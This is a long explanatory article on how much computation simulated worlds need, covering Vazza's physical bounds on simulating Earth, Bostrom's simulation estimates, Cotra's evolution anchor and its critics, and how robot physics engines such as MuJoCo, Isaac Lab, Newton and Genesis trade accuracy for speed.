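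These figures depend on two debatable assumptions. The first is that the simulation must store as much information as the space could possibly hold. The Earth has about 1.3 × 10⁵⁰ atoms, so 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ bits is more than 10²⁴ bits per atom. Vazza acknowledges that some descriptions need much less, and cites his own finding that about 4 × 10¹⁶ bits can describe the statistical evolution of the universe's large-scale structure. But he doubts that a complete, error-free simulation could reduce the requirement nearly as much.

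The other assumption is that the computer erases its whole memory at each step. A reversible computer, which never discards information, could in principle avoid that. The basic laws of motion are reversible, so each state of the simulated world contains enough information to recover the one before. Vazza answers that every real computer has to correct errors, which always discards information because it turns several faulty states into one correct state. This is a good reason to expect some heat, but the amount would depend on how often errors occur, which he does not estimate.

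### The Earth as neutrinos would reveal it

For the coarse case, Vazza looked for the finest detail that experiments have tested throughout the planet. Particle colliders test very small scales only inside their tunnels, and cosmic rays test even smaller ones only in the lowest hundred kilometres or so of the atmosphere. Neutrinos, particles that hardly interact with matter, pass through the whole Earth, and the IceCube observatory at the South Pole detects some that do. The most energetic neutrinos have a wavelength of about 1.2 × 10⁻²³ metres, and Vazza argues that a simulation with coarser detail would contradict the measurements.

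Erasing this simulation's memory once would take only as much energy as the Sun gives off in two minutes. Speed is the bigger problem. Vazza sets the time step to the 4.1 × 10⁻³² seconds that light takes to cross one neutrino wavelength, so one simulated second requires 2.4 × 10³¹ steps. He assumes the fastest computer that physics seems to allow, a microscopic black hole whose radiation carries the output. It could perform between 8 × 10¹⁵ and 5.6 × 10¹⁷ operations per second on each bit, so one simulated second would take between 4.2 × 10¹³ and 3.0 × 10¹⁵ seconds, or about 1.3 million to 95 million years. (Vazza gives the lower figure as 14 million years, but 4.2 × 10¹³ seconds is about 1.3 million years.) More processors would not help, because the available energy limits the total number of operations, and dividing it among processors slows each one in proportion.

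The short time step accounts for nearly all of these computing requirements. The coarse Earth has only about 13 bits per atom, too few to record each atom's position. Vazza also tried a longer step of 10⁻²⁰ seconds, roughly the shortest interval measured in a laboratory, which cut the computing time to 10,000 seconds or less per simulated second. The computer would still need between 10³⁷ and 10⁴⁰ watts, while the Sun produces 4 × 10²⁶.

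A simulator for training agents doesn't need to reproduce IceCube's neutrino measurements. Vazza's result applies to worlds in which scientists can run any experiment anywhere on the planet and always get the right answer. It rules out a full-fidelity Earth about as firmly as physics can rule out anything, provided the computer obeys the same physical laws as our universe. It doesn't establish how much energy a simulation needs when it can leave out most of that detail.

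### A world only as detailed as people notice

In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, the philosopher Bostrom (2003) estimated that simulating the brains of everyone who has ever lived would take 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. His 2001 draft gave a range ten times lower, based on two estimates of how many operations a human brain performs per second. Scaling up from the circuits of the retina suggests about 10¹⁴, while counting synapses (the connections between neurons) and how often they fire gives 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷.

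PBS's *Are we living in someone else's fantasy?* describes how he reached the upper figure, using 10¹⁷ operations per second for each of 100 billion people. If each lived 50 years, the total would actually be 1.6 × 10³⁷ operations. The discrepancy matters little because estimates for a single brain already differ by a factor of a thousand.

Bostrom's estimate includes almost nothing for simulating the environment. He argues that the program needs only enough detail to keep the simulated people from noticing anything odd. It can leave out the inside of the Earth and store distant stars in a highly compressed form. It would keep track of ordinary objects in inhabited places and fill in microscopic detail when somebody looks through a microscope. But it may have to simulate computers down to individual logic elements, because people can check their results. If a person noticed an error, the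 operators could edit that person's memory or rerun the simulation from a few seconds earlier.

With 1,000 bit erasures per operation at room temperature, the theoretical minimum energy for 10³⁶ operations is about 3 × 10¹⁸ joules, which the world now uses in less than two days. By contrast, Vazza's coarse simulation of Earth would require about 4 × 10⁸² bit updates for a single second.

In a commentary in the journal that published Vazza's paper, Edge and Brown (2026) argue that he refuted a claim Bostrom never made. Their essay *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis* compares a simulated world to a video game, which can show a car hitting a wall without simulating the wall's molecules. They argue that the simulation likewise needs to be correct only where someone is looking. The essay also quotes Bostrom's view that critics who assume a fully comprehensive simulation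 "miss the point."

Vazza had discussed a version of this idea. He accepts that physics puts no obvious limit on simulating one person's brain and inventing everything else. He says that simulating several people requires a consistent model of the world they share, which quickly grows into a detailed model of the planet once they do physical experiments. Edge and Brown say he asserts this without arguing for it. In April 2026 Vazza replied on Mastodon that he stood by his result and had tested the versions of the hypothesis that physics can test.

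The two calculations are compatible because Vazza estimates the resources needed to simulate matter whether or not anyone observes it, while Bostrom estimates those needed to simulate brains and only as much of their surroundings as they would notice. Edge and Brown are right that shared experience doesn't require simulating everything at once. But their approach would also need resources that neither side has estimated, because the program must store each detail it generates and keep it consistent with every later measurement. The amount would depend on how much people observe and how cleverly they experiment.

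Bostrom's standard is too low for training agents, because an agent needs correct answers wherever its skills have to work in reality, even if nobody in the simulation could tell the difference. Simulated people might never notice that the program had made up the result of a drug trial, and editing their memories could hide the error if they did, but an agent trained on made-up results would learn nothing about real drugs.

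### The computation in evolution

Designers could also use a simulated world to evolve intelligence rather than to teach an agent facts about reality. They would create conditions in which intelligence is useful and let selection produce it. That world could then differ from ours, as long as it rewarded general problem-solving.

Ajeya Cotra estimated the computation this took in nature in a 2020 report on when AI might have effects as large as the Industrial Revolution. Sempere, in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes her calculation in full. She puts the first neurons about 600 million years ago, which she rounds to 10¹⁶ seconds. For the number of animals she uses nematodes, tiny worms of which about 10²¹ are alive at any time, and she assumes that each worm's nervous system performs 10⁴ FLOP/s. Together they perform 10²⁵ FLOP/s, so over the whole period

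10¹⁶ seconds × 10²⁵ FLOP/s = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Larger brains do not add much to the total. Seven billion human brains at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each would add 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, about as much as the nematodes require, and humans did not exist for most of the period.

Cotra estimated that evolution used 10⁴¹ FLOP, counting only the computation inside neurons. An exascale computer would need 3 × 10¹⁵ years to perform that much computation. She used the figure as one of six estimates of the computation needed to train transformative AI and gave it a weight of 10%. She reasoned that human engineers should be able to design learning systems at least about as efficient as natural selection, so they should need no more computation than evolution did.

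### The cost of the animals' world

Sempere objected in 2022 that neurons cannot be simulated alone, because what they do depends on what the animal senses. He compared this with training AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, which requires a computer to run the neural network and also keep track of the board. Tracking a Go board takes almost no computation, but simulating a world in which animals hunt, hide and mate could take a great deal.

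The total can be written as

C = T × N × (b + e)

where T is the length of time, N is the number of animals, b is the computation in one animal's nervous system and e is the computation for its share of the world. Cotra's estimate sets e to zero. The environment costs as much as the neurons when e equals b, which is only 10⁴ FLOP/s per animal.

Sempere suggests the game Minecraft as a simple world. He estimates that running it takes about 500 GFLOP/s (5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s), by adding the peak speeds of the recommended processor and graphics card. In their 2023 review of such objections, *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt also consider an atmospheric model that ran on Japan's Earth Simulator, a supercomputer with a peak speed of 4.1 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

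| Simulated surroundings | FLOP/s in total | FLOP over 10¹⁶ seconds | Compared with Cotra's 10⁴¹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Minecraft world for all animals | 5 × 10¹¹ | 5 × 10²⁷ | 20 trillion times less |
| One global atmosphere | 4 × 10¹³ | 4 × 10²⁹ | 240 billion times less |
| 10⁴ FLOP/s for each animal | 10²⁵ | 10⁴¹ | Equal |
| One Minecraft world for each animal | 5 × 10³² | 5 × 10⁴⁸ | 50 million times more |

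A realistic number of Minecraft worlds lies somewhere between one shared by all 10²¹ worms and one for each worm. In a single shared world, each worm would get one arithmetic operation about every 63 years, so nothing could happen to it during its life. A separate world for each worm is equally hard to justify, because more than nine tenths of the 500 GFLOP/s comes from the graphics card, which draws pictures for a human player, and nematodes have no eyes that could form an image.

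Most of the disagreement is about how much detail the small animals need. Giving each of 10 billion large animals its own Minecraft world would take 5 × 10³⁷ FLOP over the whole period, only 0.05% of Cotra's estimate. For a worm following a smell through soil, 10⁴ FLOP/s might be enough, since it would allow the simulator to update the worm's position and a few sensor readings many times a second. It would not be enough if evolution depended on the movement of individual soil grains, or on the mechanics of a body squeezing between them.

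Another possibility is to allocate the computation by area. Devoting 10²⁵ FLOP/s to the Earth's surface would double Cotra's estimate and provide about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per square metre. A plot ten metres on each side would get 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s, several times what Sempere allows for Minecraft. About two million worms would share each square metre, and the program would have to simulate their soil only once.

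### Replies to the objection

The most direct reply from defenders of the estimate is that a simple game world might be enough. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Jennifer Lin, another critic of Cotra's report, thinks the environment could take up a significant share of the total cost but does not expect it to hold up progress, given the state of virtual reality. Evolution may also need a less detailed environment than it seems to, because much of what makes intelligence useful to an animal is the behaviour of other animals, and Cotra's figure already includes their brains. However, the animals would still need bodies. Lin lists simulating sense organs and limbs as a separate requirement, since without them a better brain gives an animal no advantage.

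Designers could also make the simulation more efficient by using little compute on empty areas, choosing a smaller planet with more habitable land, skipping long periods in which nothing relevant happened, and replacing natural selection with better search methods. But it is hard to know what they can safely leave out. Ahuja and Schmidt tried for about 15 hours to define the smallest adequate world, and gave up. They could not tell which periods of evolutionary history were irrelevant, or which microbes had shaped the animals that mattered. A sealed dome would save space, but conditions inside a real one would depend on the climate outside.

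Cotra's estimate is attractive because it relies on something that really happened. Once designers start removing parts of the world, the estimate depends on their guess about what evolution could have done without. The reply may be right about how much computation is needed, but removing those parts also removes much of the evidence that the method works.

The remaining reply is that Cotra's figure was a generous upper bound, because researchers can choose what to optimize, while natural selection produced intelligence only as a by-product of survival. Real training runs support this. Ahuja and Schmidt cite an estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. On Cotra's scale, that is about two seconds of evolution, but GPT-4 can do far more than two seconds of worm evolution would suggest. If AI needs much less computation than evolution used, adding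 the computation needed to simulate an environment has little effect on forecasts.

Sempere mostly accepts this as a point about forecasts, and suggests that readers change theirs by between 0.1% and 10%. He objects to using the estimate as a bound. He had found it persuasive because he believed that anyone who used as much computation as evolution did would probably get something as intelligent as a human. That argument fails if 10⁴¹ FLOP leaves out most of the computation. Misha Yagudin, who discussed the objection with him, suggested that an extra 10% would be within the estimate's margin of error, ten times more would be a mistake, and 10¹⁰ times more would be a disaster. The error is small at 10⁴ FLOP/s per worm, but close to Yagudin's threshold for a disaster if a game is run for every worm.

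None of these totals includes how long the simulation would take to run. To simulate 10¹⁶ seconds in ten years, a computer would have to finish each simulated second in about 30 nanoseconds. If the animals' world needs 100 steps per second, each step gets 0.3 nanoseconds, roughly one clock cycle of a modern processor. Extra processors cannot shorten the wait, because the generations have to run in order. Any practical version would therefore have to simulate a shorter history or make evolution work in far fewer generations, and the estimate does not show whether either is possible.

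### Counting molecules, sunlight and calories

Ahuja and Schmidt also describe estimates that don't start from neurons. The blogger Meandering Moose argued that evolution acts on DNA, so a true upper bound has to include molecules. The calculation takes 10¹⁰ people with 10²⁸ atoms each and multiplies by a million to cover all other life and the environment. At 1 FLOP per atom per second for 10¹⁶ seconds, the total is 10⁶⁰ FLOP.

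The estimate of 10⁶⁰ is far too low for everything it is meant to include. Using the same rate as for the glass of water, 10¹⁸ FLOP per atom per second, would raise the total to 10⁷⁸. The estimate is also based on only about half as many atoms as the atmosphere contains. But 10⁶⁰ may still be much more than evolution requires, since nothing suggests that intelligence depends on the path of every molecule.

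Ege Erdil, another forecaster, started from energy. The Earth receives about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year, which by Landauer's bound could erase about 10⁴⁷ bits at 3 degrees above absolute zero. He then reduced this in four steps:

- by a factor of 100, because the Earth's surface is about 300 degrees above absolute zero;
- by 100 to 1,000, because one FLOP requires that many erasures;
- by 10,000 to 100,000, because physical systems work far above Landauer's minimum;
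- by 100 to 1,000, because most sunlight does nothing for evolution.

This leaves around 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years. The energy supply is well known, but the reductions are rough guesses. The method also assumes that simulating a process takes no more energy than the process itself, which Ahuja and Schmidt point out may be false. It is plainly false for the glass of water, where one simulated second would take more than a year of the planet's sunlight. Erdil's figure may be an upper bound on how much information processing life has done, but not on the computation needed to simulate life on a digital computer.

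Ahuja and Schmidt tried to improve on Erdil's method by replacing his reductions with a measured conversion rate. They divided the energy in a person's daily food by the computation the brain performs to get the energy per FLOP, then applied this rate to all the energy the Earth absorbed over a billion years. They regard the result as an upper bound because the human body should convert energy into computation more efficiently than the average part of the Earth's surface. They report about 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, slightly below Cotra's figure. Using only the energy the brain consumes gives 6 × 10⁴⁰.

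Their result is hard to reproduce. A person uses about 100 watts, so at Cotra's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a human brain, each joule supports 10¹³ FLOP. A billion years of the Earth's energy is 4 × 10³³ joules, which gives 4 × 10⁴⁶ FLOP, two million times their upper bound. One year's energy gives 4 × 10³⁷ FLOP, close to their best guess of 1.8 × 10³⁷, so the calculation may have left out the factor of a billion years. If so, the method doesn't tighten Cotra's estimate, and its bound is even higher than Erdil's.

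The estimates range from 10⁴⁰ to 10⁶⁰ FLOP mainly because researchers disagree about what counts as computation. Ahuja and Schmidt themselves doubt that FLOP is a sensible unit for evolution. They distinguish between what evolution did and what people would have to compute to get a similar result. Only the second matters for building a simulator, and none of these methods measures it directly.

### Whether evolution was lucky

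Even if we knew exactly how much computation evolution used, we wouldn't know how often it produces observers. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out that observers always find themselves on a planet where evolution produced observers. If that happened on only one planet in a trillion, its inhabitants would still see a history in which every necessary step had succeeded. The history of life on Earth therefore can't show on its own that a second run would probably work.

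In the worst case, the designers would have to repeat the whole simulation until one run produced intelligent life. Erdil's calculation, as Ahuja and Schmidt summarize it, suggests a smaller correction, at most a factor of a million. He uses a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which intelligent life requires several "hard steps," each of which would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. If there are n such steps, the chance of completing them all within time T is approximately proportional to Tⁿ when that chance is small. One long run is therefore much more useful than many short ones. With six hard steps, doubling the time makes success 64 times as likely, while running two separate simulations only doubles the chance.

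In Hanson's middle scenario, one expanding civilization arises for every 10²⁰ planets. If each planet's chance was 1 in 10²⁰, a simulation would have to run about 10^(20/n) times longer to make success likely, where n is the number of hard steps. That factor is roughly 2,200 for Hanson's estimate of six steps. Across his plausible range, it falls from about 5 million for three steps to about 50 for twelve. All of this extra time would have to be simulated in sequence.

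Erdil also gives a reason why no correction may be needed. In Hanson's model, the hard steps on a successful planet are spread about evenly through its history, which would put the most recent one around 300 million years ago. Erdil argues that the abilities that matter for general intelligence appeared within the last 10 million years, too quickly to have been a hard step. Cotra's count begins with the first neurons, so hard steps before then, such as the origin of life, wouldn't affect it either. This conclusion depends on Hanson's model and on the assumption that nothing essential to intelligence evolved earlier.

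Other animals provide evidence that depends less on such models. Crows and octopuses solve new problems, and their ancestors separated from ours long before any of the three lineages had a large brain. People would exist whether or not octopuses were clever, so the selection effect doesn't explain these cases. They suggest that a re-run would often produce animals that can solve new problems. Only humans have gone on to do science, and because only a species that had done so could ask this question, their success is little evidence of how often a re-run would get that far.

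## How physics engines for robots trade accuracy for speed

Robot simulators save computation by treating most objects as rigid instead of simulating atoms and eddies. Six numbers describe a rigid mug's position and orientation, six more describe its motion, and predicting how it flies through the air takes very little arithmetic. Contact is harder to simulate. When the mug lands on a table, the engine has to calculate forces that appear within a fraction of a millisecond, and engines differ mainly in how they approximate these forces.

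### One update of a rigid-body engine

Suppose a gripper is pushing a mug across a table, and the engine updates the scene every 4 milliseconds. The engine starts by turning the policy's command into torques at the robot's joints. A simple motor model works like a spring and a damper:

torque = k × (target angle − actual angle) − d × joint speed

*Isaac Lab* also offers models that delay the command, limit the torque at high speed, or use a neural network trained on measurements from a real motor.

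Next, the engine looks for contacts. A hundred objects make 4,950 pairs, so a quick test discards every pair whose surrounding boxes don't overlap. A slower test on the remaining pairs finds where the surfaces are closest, which way they face, and the gap φ between them. This test is much faster for convex shapes, which have no holes or hollows, but a mug modeled as a convex shape can't hold water, and its handle has no opening. Some engines can instead use a signed distance field, a three-dimensional grid that stores the distance from each grid point to the nearest surface. It can represent hollow shapes but takes more memory.

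The engine then sets up the equation of motion for the whole scene:

M(v⁺ − v) = (τ − c) dt + Jᵀλ dt

Here v and v⁺ are the velocities before and after the update, M contains the masses, τ contains the motor torques, and c covers gravity and the effects of rotation. dt is the time step, λ is the list of contact forces, and J converts the motion of joints and bodies into motion at the points of contact. The contact solver finds v⁺ and λ, the only unknowns, and the engine then moves everything at the new velocities for 4 milliseconds.

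Most robotics engines describe a robot by its joint angles, so numerical errors can't pull its limbs apart. This works less well when the rods in a leg form a closed loop, because the engine needs extra constraints to keep the loop closed. *Isaac Lab* reports that the solver needs more iterations to keep the simulation stable for Digit, a humanoid robot with such legs.

When the next policy command is due, the program produces the sensor readings. It traces rays through the scene for a distance sensor and renders an image for each camera.

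### Why contact is hard to compute

At one point of contact between rigid bodies, the gap φ and the force λₙ that pushes the surfaces apart must satisfy

φ ≥ 0, λₙ ≥ 0, and φλₙ = 0

Bodies can't overlap, and they can push each other but not pull. Since the product is zero, there is no force across an open gap. Friction adds a limit on the sideways force λₜ:

|λₜ| ≤ μλₙ

If the surfaces stick, friction is as strong as it needs to be to prevent sliding, up to the limit. If they slide, friction equals the limit and opposes the motion. A 300-gram mug presses on the table with 2.9 newtons, so with μ = 0.5 the limit is about 1.5 newtons. A push of 1 newton doesn't move the mug, but a push of 2 newtons accelerates it at about 1.8 metres per second squared.

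The forces on one mug are easy to compute, but every contact can be open, sticking or sliding, so 20 contacts have 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combinations. The forces also depend on one another. Many engines therefore use an iterative method such as projected Gauss–Seidel, which handles one contact at a time. For each contact, it computes the force that would satisfy the conditions if all other forces stayed the same, and reduces that force if it exceeds a limit. After going through all the contacts, it starts again with the updated forces.

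Two blocks of weight W, stacked on a table, show how this works. The correct forces are 2W under the lower block and W between the blocks. The solver starts with both forces at zero. It first puts W under the lower block, which would support that block alone, then W/2 between the blocks, which makes both fall at the same speed. The second round gives 1.5W and 0.75W, and the third gives 1.75W and 0.875W. The error halves each round, so it falls below 1% after seven. With ten blocks, the slowest-shrinking part of the error shrinks by only 2.4% per round, so the same accuracy takes nearly 200 rounds. If the engine stops after 20, the table doesn't fully support the stack, and the blocks sink into one another.

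A simulator needs fewer rounds to find the forces if it starts from a better guess. *GS-Playground* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that starts each update from the forces found in the previous one. The paper reports that this typically reduces the number of rounds from over 50 to fewer than 10 for stable stacks. The advantage is smaller when contacts are changing quickly, such as when a tower collapses, because the old forces are then a poor guess.

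### What engines relax

An engine can let bodies overlap slightly and push them apart with a force that grows with the overlap, instead of enforcing the conditions exactly. MuJoCo, an engine developed by Google DeepMind, uses these soft contacts. They make finding the forces a convex optimization problem, which has a single lowest point, so the solver can't get stuck at a wrong answer. The forces also change smoothly with the state, which helps methods that improve a policy by differentiating through the simulator.

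Jia and colleagues argue that soft contacts feel "spongy" and let heavy loads drift. Their engine keeps the strict conditions and gives up the smooth derivatives. It also simplifies friction by limiting the force separately along two perpendicular directions. The two limits form a square instead of a circle, so a mug pushed diagonally can meet up to 41% more friction than one pushed along either direction.

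Borse, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ComFree-Sim*, remove the iteration altogether. Their engine predicts how the bodies would move if nothing touched, measures how far that motion would break the contact conditions, and applies a corrective force. For one contact without friction, the force is

λₙ = max(0, −K(φ + u dt) − Du)

where u is the predicted speed at which the gap opens (negative if it closes), K is a stiffness and D is a damping constant. Each force needs only information about its own contact, so doubling the contacts roughly doubles the work. But the solver doesn't balance the forces against each other within an update. In a stack, the weight of the upper block reaches the table only over several updates, as the lower block moves down and presses harder.

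In one test, 125 objects, each about 5 centimetres wide, fell onto a flat surface. After 1,000 simulation steps, they overlapped by an average of 1.7 millimetres in MuJoCo Warp, a version of MuJoCo for GPUs, and by 0.9 to 3.9 millimetres in ComFree-Sim, depending on its stiffness and damping settings. Errors of this size are probably acceptable for a pile of toys, but they make the simulation useless for a plug that must fit a socket with a tenth of a millimetre to spare.

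Sliding has an error of its own. ComFree-Sim replaces the original conditions with a combined one:

μ × sliding speed ≤ opening speed + φ/dt

At a steady height the opening speed is zero, so the gap must be at least the friction coefficient μ × sliding speed × the time step dt. With μ = 0.5 and a 4-millisecond step, a mug sliding at 10 centimetres per second would ride 0.2 millimetres above the table, ignoring the softness of the contact, which lets it sink. A shorter time step reduces the gap but requires more updates.

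Grasping depends more on these approximations, because friction alone may hold up the object. If a simulated mug slips by 0.01 millimetres per update, at 250 updates a second, it slides 2.5 millimetres each second and soon falls out of the gripper. Real fingertips flatten against a mug and resist twisting, but point contacts can't, so a simulated mug held between two fingertips can swing freely about the line joining them. ComFree-Sim adds separate limits for twisting and rolling friction. Some other engines compute the pressure over a whole patch of surface, which is more realistic but takes more arithmetic.

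Users can make a simulation more accurate, but slower, by changing its settings. In an example from NVIDIA's *Newton Adds Contact-Rich Manipulation and Locomotion Capabilities for Industrial Robotics*, a simulated arm picks up a cube using time steps of about 4.2 milliseconds and up to 20 solver iterations per step. The example also sets the stiffness of friction, relative to the forces that keep objects from overlapping, to 1,000 times MuJoCo's default, which reduces slipping.

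### Cloth, cables, liquids and sand

A physics engine needs far more numbers to describe an object that changes shape than a rigid one. A cloth represented by 100 × 100 points needs 60,000 numbers for position and velocity, compared with 12 for a rigid mug. Any part of the cloth can also touch any other part, so the engine has many more possible contacts to check.

Stiff materials also require a shorter time step, because in a simple method a wave can cross only about one gap between points per update, as on a fluid grid. Waves travel through soft rubber at roughly 50 metres per second, so points 5 millimetres apart need an update every 0.1 milliseconds, 40 times as often as the rigid mug. Implicit methods avoid this limit by solving for the forces and new positions of all the points together, but each update takes much more computation.

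Engines use different methods for different materials:

- The finite element method divides a solid into small blocks, usually tetrahedra, and computes how each one resists stretching and shearing. PhysX, the physics engine in *Isaac Lab*, uses it for soft bodies.
- Position-based dynamics moves points directly until they satisfy constraints, such as a fixed distance between neighbours. It is fast and stable, but in its basic form a material becomes stiffer when the solver runs more rounds. PhysX uses it for liquids and inflatable objects.
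- Vertex block descent adjusts one point at a time to reduce the energy of the whole object. Points that don't affect each other directly can move at the same time, which suits a GPU. Newton, the engine NVIDIA helped develop, uses it for cables, cloth and rubber parts.
- The material point method stores mass and velocity on particles, transfers them to a grid to compute forces, and then moves the particles. Newton uses it for sand and other granular ground.

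The last method is useful for sand. A litre of grains half a millimetre wide contains about 9 million of them. If each grain touches six others, there are nearly 28 million contacts, so engines usually treat sand as a continuous material with internal friction. This works for simulating a robot's foot sinking into a beach, but not for simulating a robot picking up a single grain.

NVIDIA calls cables "among the hardest objects to simulate reliably." Simulating a robot handling a cable requires two solvers that exchange forces. In NVIDIA's example, MuJoCo Warp simulates the robot, and vertex block descent simulates the cable and simplified copies of the robot's links. The cable's pull on the robot is applied one update late. This avoids the extra computation of solving both systems together, but if the connection is very stiff, the delay can make the force overshoot and the cable shake.

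### Thousands of copies on one GPU

A GPU can apply the same instruction to thousands of pieces of data at once. Simulating a single robot with 30 joints leaves most of the GPU idle, so the software simulates thousands of copies of the robot together. It stores their joint angles in one large array, with a row for each copy, and does the same for velocities and forces. One instruction can then update the first joint of 4,096 robots. The policy runs on the same GPU, so it can read observations and write actions without sending data to the main processor. According to *Isaac Lab*, its predecessor Isaac Gym used this approach to cut training for complex robot tasks from days to hours.

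The renderer draws the camera images for many copies in one request by arranging them as tiles in one large image. *Isaac Lab* could run several thousand cameras with tiles, but ran out of memory above 48 with its most realistic method, which renders each view separately.

Parallel simulation has some limits. All copies advance together, so one with many difficult contacts can delay the others. In PhysX, only the CPU can change properties such as mass and friction, which slows domain randomization. A GPU may also add forces in a different order each time, which changes the rounding errors, so copies that start out identical can end up in different states.

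The CPU also affects benchmark results. In *Isaac Lab*'s drawer-opening task, a workstation with one GeForce 5090 performed nearly as well as a server with two RTX Pro 6000 GPUs, mostly because the workstation's CPU runs single tasks very fast. When engines are tested on different computers, differences in their results may therefore come from the hardware rather than the engines.

Total simulation speed rises almost in proportion to the number of GPUs. Isaac Lab's *Performance Benchmarks* reports 72,000 steps per second for a humanoid crossing rough ground on one L40 GPU, 290,000 on four and 1.2 million on sixteen, excluding learning. Each simulated robot runs slowly, however. On an RTX 4090, 4,096 humanoids completed 94,000 steps per second, or 23 per robot. Each simulated second takes 50 control steps, so each robot ran at less than half of real-time speed.

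### How long a simulated year takes

At 100,000 control steps per second in total, and 50 steps per simulated second, a simulator produces

100,000 / 50 = 2,000 simulated seconds per second

At a combined rate of about 2,000 simulated seconds per real second, a year of experience (about 31.5 million seconds) takes 4.4 hours to simulate. That year is divided among thousands of copies, so it doesn't show what happens to one robot after a year of wear.

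Measured speeds vary widely. In the table below, the eight-GPU figures come from the paper *Isaac Lab* and the others from Isaac Lab's benchmark page. All the figures include learning time. Neither source gives the control rate, so the times are based on an assumed 50 steps per simulated second. At 100 steps, all the times would double.

| Task | Hardware | Steps per second | Time for one simulated year |
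|---|---|---|---|
| Arm opens a drawer, no camera | 8 RTX Pro 6000 | 1,600,000 | 16 minutes |
| Hand grasps and lifts an object, no camera | 8 RTX Pro 6000 | 900,000 | 29 minutes |
| Cart balances a pole, no camera | 1 RTX 4090 | 510,000 | 52 minutes |
| Humanoid crosses rough ground, no camera | 1 RTX 4090 | 82,000 | 5.3 hours |
| Cart balances a pole, with colour camera | 1 RTX 4090 | 32,000 | 14 hours |

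Adding a camera to the pole-balancing task makes training 16 times slower. When the simulator runs without learning, the drop is larger, from 1.1 million steps per second to 50,000. Part of the drop comes from running 1,024 copies of the task instead of 4,096, but memory is one reason to run fewer. The camera version used 16.7 gigabytes of GPU memory, five times as much as the version without a camera, even though it ran only a quarter as many copies.

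The pole and cart are also about the simplest machine anyone trains on. Simulating a humanoid or a robot hand takes much more physics computation, so adding a camera would probably slow those tasks by a smaller factor, though they already run more slowly without one.

### The dispute over Genesis

Total throughput can make a simulator look faster than it is in practice. In December 2024, university and industry researchers released Genesis, a free simulator that they said could run at 43 million steps per second, or 430,000 times real time. News sites repeated the claim in headlines such as The Decoder's *Genesis speeds up AI robot training with simulations 430000x faster than reality*. A report quoted in Slashdot's *New Physics Sim Trains Robots 430,000 Times Faster Than Reality* said an hour of computing would give a robot ten years of training experience.

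The 43 million steps per second were the total for about 30,000 simulated copies of a robot arm on one RTX 4090. Each copy ran at about 1,400 steps per second, or 14 times real time. Training simulators' speeds are normally added up across copies, but a reader who sees "430,000 times faster than reality" may well think the simulator can run a year of one robot's motion in a little over a minute.

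A more serious problem was that the published figure came from a scene in which the arm was static, as Genesis confirmed in its reply to critics. The contact solver has almost nothing to compute when an arm is motionless and touches nothing. Critics also noticed small print saying that one of the project's speed-comparison videos used a hibernation setting, which appears to skip objects that have come to rest. That is sensible for simulating a warehouse full of boxes, but speeds measured this way indicate little about training, because a robot that is learning moves constantly and spends much of its time bumping into things.

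One critic's blog post claimed that Genesis was 150 times slower than advertised. That would be about 290,000 steps per second, which is still fast. Isaac Lab reports 200,000 steps per second without learning for a robot hand turning a cube on the same kind of GPU, although the tasks and time steps may differ.

Genesis published its test scripts and a much longer set of comparisons, which covered moving arms, collisions between parts of the same arm, and hands grasping and shaking objects. This was a better response than another headline figure because anyone could rerun the tests. The critics seem to have been right about the original number, which was a real measurement, but of a task that nobody needs to train.

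Simulator speeds are hard to compare fairly, even when developers try to be careful. *Performance Benchmarking*, by the developers of the robot simulator ManiSkill, matches its tasks to Isaac Lab's but notes that the two simulators use different rendering techniques, so the one that renders faster may simply be producing less realistic images. A useful test of physics speed would also fix the time step and the permitted error, since an engine can double its throughput by halving its solver iterations.

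Genesis has since changed its emphasis. Genesis AI, the company behind the current version, describes simulation in *The Role of Simulation in Scalable Robotics* mainly as a way to test robot policies quickly, not just as a source of training data.

### The tools in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Isaac Lab still used PhysX as its main engine, with early support for Newton. NVIDIA, Google DeepMind and Disney Research founded Newton, now a Linux Foundation project, and released version 1.0 in March 2026. It lets developers combine solvers for robots, cloth and sand. MuJoCo Warp handles most rigid robots, and Disney's Kamino solver handles machines with closed loops.

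NVIDIA says that MuJoCo Warp simulates locomotion 252 times faster and manipulation 475 times faster than MJX, an older GPU version of MuJoCo. NVIDIA names the GPU but doesn't say whether both engines ran the same number of copies with the same time step and solver accuracy. MJX reserves computation for contacts that might occur and wastes much of it in complicated scenes, so a large gain over MJX doesn't imply a similar gain over PhysX.

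Faster physics also speeds up only part of training. On the RTX 4090, simulation took about 87% of the training time for Isaac Lab's humanoid and 46% for the pole-balancing task without a camera. Even if simulation took no time, training would be about 8 times as fast for the humanoid and less than twice as fast for the pole.

GS-Playground concentrates on images, which it renders using Gaussian splatting. This technique represents a scene as many soft coloured blobs fitted to photographs. Jia and colleagues remove about 70% of the blobs from static scenes and report 10,000 images per second, at 640 × 480 pixels, for 2,048 copies on one RTX 4090. That is very fast for photorealistic images, but it is only five images per second for each copy. At one image per control step and 50 steps per simulated second, rendering a simulated year would take 44 hours. The system handles only rigid objects,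 so a robot can't use it to practise tasks such as folding a towel.

Borse and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by running their engine, ComFree-Sim, and MuJoCo Warp on the same computer, with the same collision detection and the same method for advancing the state. ComFree-Sim was about three times faster for stacked objects and nearly twice as fast for a hand holding a cube. But in the stacking test it used the settings that had produced the deepest overlap in the earlier drop test, 3.9 millimetres compared with MuJoCo Warp's 1.7. Stiffer settings need no more arithmetic per update, so ComFree-Sim may keep its speed advantage with them. The team also says that its engine typically benefits from a shorter time step than MuJoCo Warp, which would cancel some of the gain because simulating the same length of time would take more steps.

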